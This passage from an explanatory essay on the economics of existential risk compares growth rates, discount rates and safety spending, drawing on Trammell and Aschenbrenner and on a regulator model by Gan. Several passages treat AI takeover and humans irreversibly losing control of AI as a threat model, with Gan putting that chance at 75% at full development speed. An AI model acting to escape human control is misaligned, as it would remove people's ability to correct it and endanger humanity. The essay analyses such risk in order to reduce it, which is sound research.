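If progress stops while the hazard is 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction is 63% within 1,000 years and approaches 100% over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, a catastrophe would be almost certain.

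Faster progress can improve the chance of long-term survival only if later technologies eventually bring the hazard close to zero, because otherwise extinction is certain at any speed.

The argument also holds only if all technologies speed up together. In one example, safety improves on a fixed schedule, and speeding up only the dangerous technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. The argument therefore does not support accelerating AI while safety research continues at its old pace.

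Faster progress can also bring danger sooner, even when it lowers the total risk. Suppose humanity has to pass through a fairly safe stage, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, and then a dangerous stage, with a hazard of 0.5% a year, before the risk ends.

| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each stage | 50 years | 25 years |
| Chance of extinction within 50 years | 4.9% | 13.9% |
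| Chance of extinction ever | 25.9% | 13.9% |

If welfare is otherwise the same on both paths and the population is constant, a planner with ρ above about 2.4% prefers normal speed to faster progress, even though normal speed nearly doubles the eventual risk. Higher consumption on the faster path would raise that threshold. Faster progress therefore lowers total risk whatever the discount rate, but it does not always raise discounted welfare. If the hazard is already constant or falling as technology advances, faster progress improves the chance of survival at every date, and this objection no longer applies.

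### Why richer societies give up more for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why the hazard would eventually fall by treating safety as a luxury. Poor societies adopt risky technologies as they arrive. Richer societies give up more consumption to reduce the danger, because the value of a year of life rises with consumption. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern in pollution.

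In their model, technology sets the most that people could consume, A, and a planner chooses the share x that they actually consume. The yearly hazard is

h = constant × A^α × x^β

with β greater than both α and 1, and α above zero. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, and consuming a smaller share lowers it.

A simple case uses α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2, with people already near the utility ceiling. After the planner has started to pay for safety, technology improves until people could consume eight times as much. The best policy is then to cut the share they consume to a quarter of what it was, so consumption doubles and the hazard halves. If the share had stayed the same, the hazard would have risen eightfold.

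In this model, humanity can have a chance of surviving indefinitely whatever the planner's discount rate, but γ has to be high enough for the hazard to fall quickly. In the example, the hazard falls exponentially for any γ above 1. Under log utility (γ = 1), it falls only in inverse proportion to time. The yearly hazards then add up without limit, so extinction is eventually certain if ρ is above zero.

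The amount of risk also depends on ρ. With γ = 2 and technology improving at 2% a year, a planner with Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5% would start paying for safety almost 70 years later than one with Stern's 0.1%. Once both were paying, the less patient planner would accept about six times the hazard at the same level of technology. (These figures assume that the hazard is small compared with ρ.)

The prospect of faster growth can make the planner more careful even before the growth arrives, because people who expect a richer future have more to lose from extinction and are willing to sacrifice more to prevent it.

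All of this assumes that somebody can choose safety for everyone, but competing companies may not do so. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the market is large enough, companies race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. After the kind of takeover that Growiec and Prettner model, humans may no longer be able to buy safety as they grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures can make acceleration more dangerous.

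### The growth rate with the least risk

Transition risk can reverse the case for faster development. If each new technology carries a fixed risk when humanity first tries it, developing it sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never developing it avoids that risk. Jones's one-time probability δ is a risk of this kind. If trying many new technologies at once is disproportionately dangerous, faster progress raises the total risk.

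The next table combines the two kinds of risk, using invented numbers. State risk is 0.1% a year. Transition risk is 0.025% a year at 2% growth and quadruples whenever the growth rate doubles.

| Growth in technology | Years to double | Total yearly hazard | Extinction risk per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 0.11% | 7.1% |
| 2% | 35 | 0.125% | 4.2% |
| 4% | 17 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 8% | 9 | 0.5% | 4.2% |
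| 16% | 4 | 1.7% | 7.1% |

Total risk is lowest at 4% growth. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk, so the trade-off that made ρ and γ important disappears, although the objection about timing still applies. Above 4%, faster growth raises both consumption and risk.

The growth rate that minimises risk depends on how dangerous the world already is. If state risk were only 0.01% a year, the safest rate would be about 1.3%. The safest rate would be zero if existing technology carried no risk, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier models for assuming this. They conclude that the safest rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

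*Strategy* (2026), from the business publication 2PM, quotes the paper's claim that the risk-minimising growth rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk. This rules out permanent stagnation as the safest policy, but it doesn't show that today's growth is below the safest rate, or that a temporary pause for safety research would increase risk. The claim is therefore narrower than the argument against technological pauses that 2PM takes the paper to make.

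### Risk and services in separate accounts

Gan never converts risk into money, so he reports catastrophe risk and services to customers separately. His scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing humans to irreversibly lose control. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as judgements, not estimates.

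A regulator in the model makes two promises. The total hazard from all AI companies must stay below 4.9% a month, and no milestone in AI development may arrive more than 12 months late. One way to keep both promises is for the leading laboratory to learn first and develop later:

1. For a year, the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research and stops improving its AI.
2. Its computing power quadruples during that year. It can then follow the original development schedule using an eighth of its computing power, where it would have needed half before.
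3. The rest goes to safety research until development finishes in month 30. Customers receive nothing until then.

The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in Gan's central case. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the service value they would have received over five years at full speed.

Some policies are impossible at any discount rate. Without safety research, the final AI would be 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the central case, no policy can reduce the danger enough within 30 months. A regulator who cannot rule out such low productivity should not promise to meet both the danger ceiling and the 30-month limit.

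Slowing AI development can make catastrophe more likely. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the share of computing power for capability research slows development and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous AI. This is the state risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe.

Gan keeps risk and services separate, so his model cannot rank two plans when one is safer and the other provides more services. At his central productivity value, the plan above leaves a 2% risk and reduces five-year services by 13%. A version with only 7.5 months of initial learning, and some computing power left for customers during development, leaves an 8% risk and reduces services by 4.1%. The model cannot determine whether removing 6 percentage points of risk is worth losing another 9% of services.

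The decision between full speed and the safer plan is easier. Gan does not weight services by the chance that people survive to use them. If services ended with a catastrophe, the safer plan, even at its minimum productivity, would deliver about three times as much expected service value over five years as full speed. It would then be better for both safety and customers, so choosing it would not require putting a value on survival. The choice between the 2% and 8% plans remains difficult, because the riskier one still delivers about 4% more expected services.

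### Is a five-year horizon a discount rate?

Gan's five-year cutoff is in effect a very strong discount. The 3% rate only slightly reduces the value of services within the five years, but the cutoff gives no value to services even a month later.

He needs a cut-off because the value of services roughly doubles every year after development ends, much faster than the 3% discount rate, so an endless sum would be infinite. But the cut-off largely determines the size of the loss. Under the first plan, customers lose all of their services over two years, 13% over five and, if the same growth continues, about 0.4% over ten. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to zero would only reduce the five-year loss from 13% to about 12%.

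The cut-off can even change whether one plan is worse than another on both risk and services. Another of Gan's plans has a full year of learning but leaves customers most of the spare computing power afterwards. At central productivity, it leaves a 9% risk and reduces services over five years by 4.7%, so it is worse in both respects than the plan with an 8% risk and a 4.1% reduction. Over two years, however, the plan with a year of learning reduces services by 51% and the other by 52%, so choosing between them requires weighing risk against services.

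Gan's main results also apply a cut-off to risk, counting danger only until development finishes. Gan assumes that the danger then ends, for example because a highly capable AI still under human control helps keep its successors safe. If the danger continued, the 8% would leave out part of the risk.

### When more growth means more risk

Comparisons that avoid the discount rate can rule out a policy that is worse in every respect, such as 1% growth in the earlier table, which is both slower and riskier than 2% growth. They cannot rank two policies when one offers more growth at a higher risk, which is the choice Jones's planner faces. In the same example, doubling the level of technology at 2% growth takes 35 years and carries a 4.2% extinction risk. At 10% growth, it takes 7 years and carries a 4.9% risk. Whether reaching that level 28 years sooner is worth an extra 0.7 percentage points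 of risk depends on ρ, γ and the value of survival.
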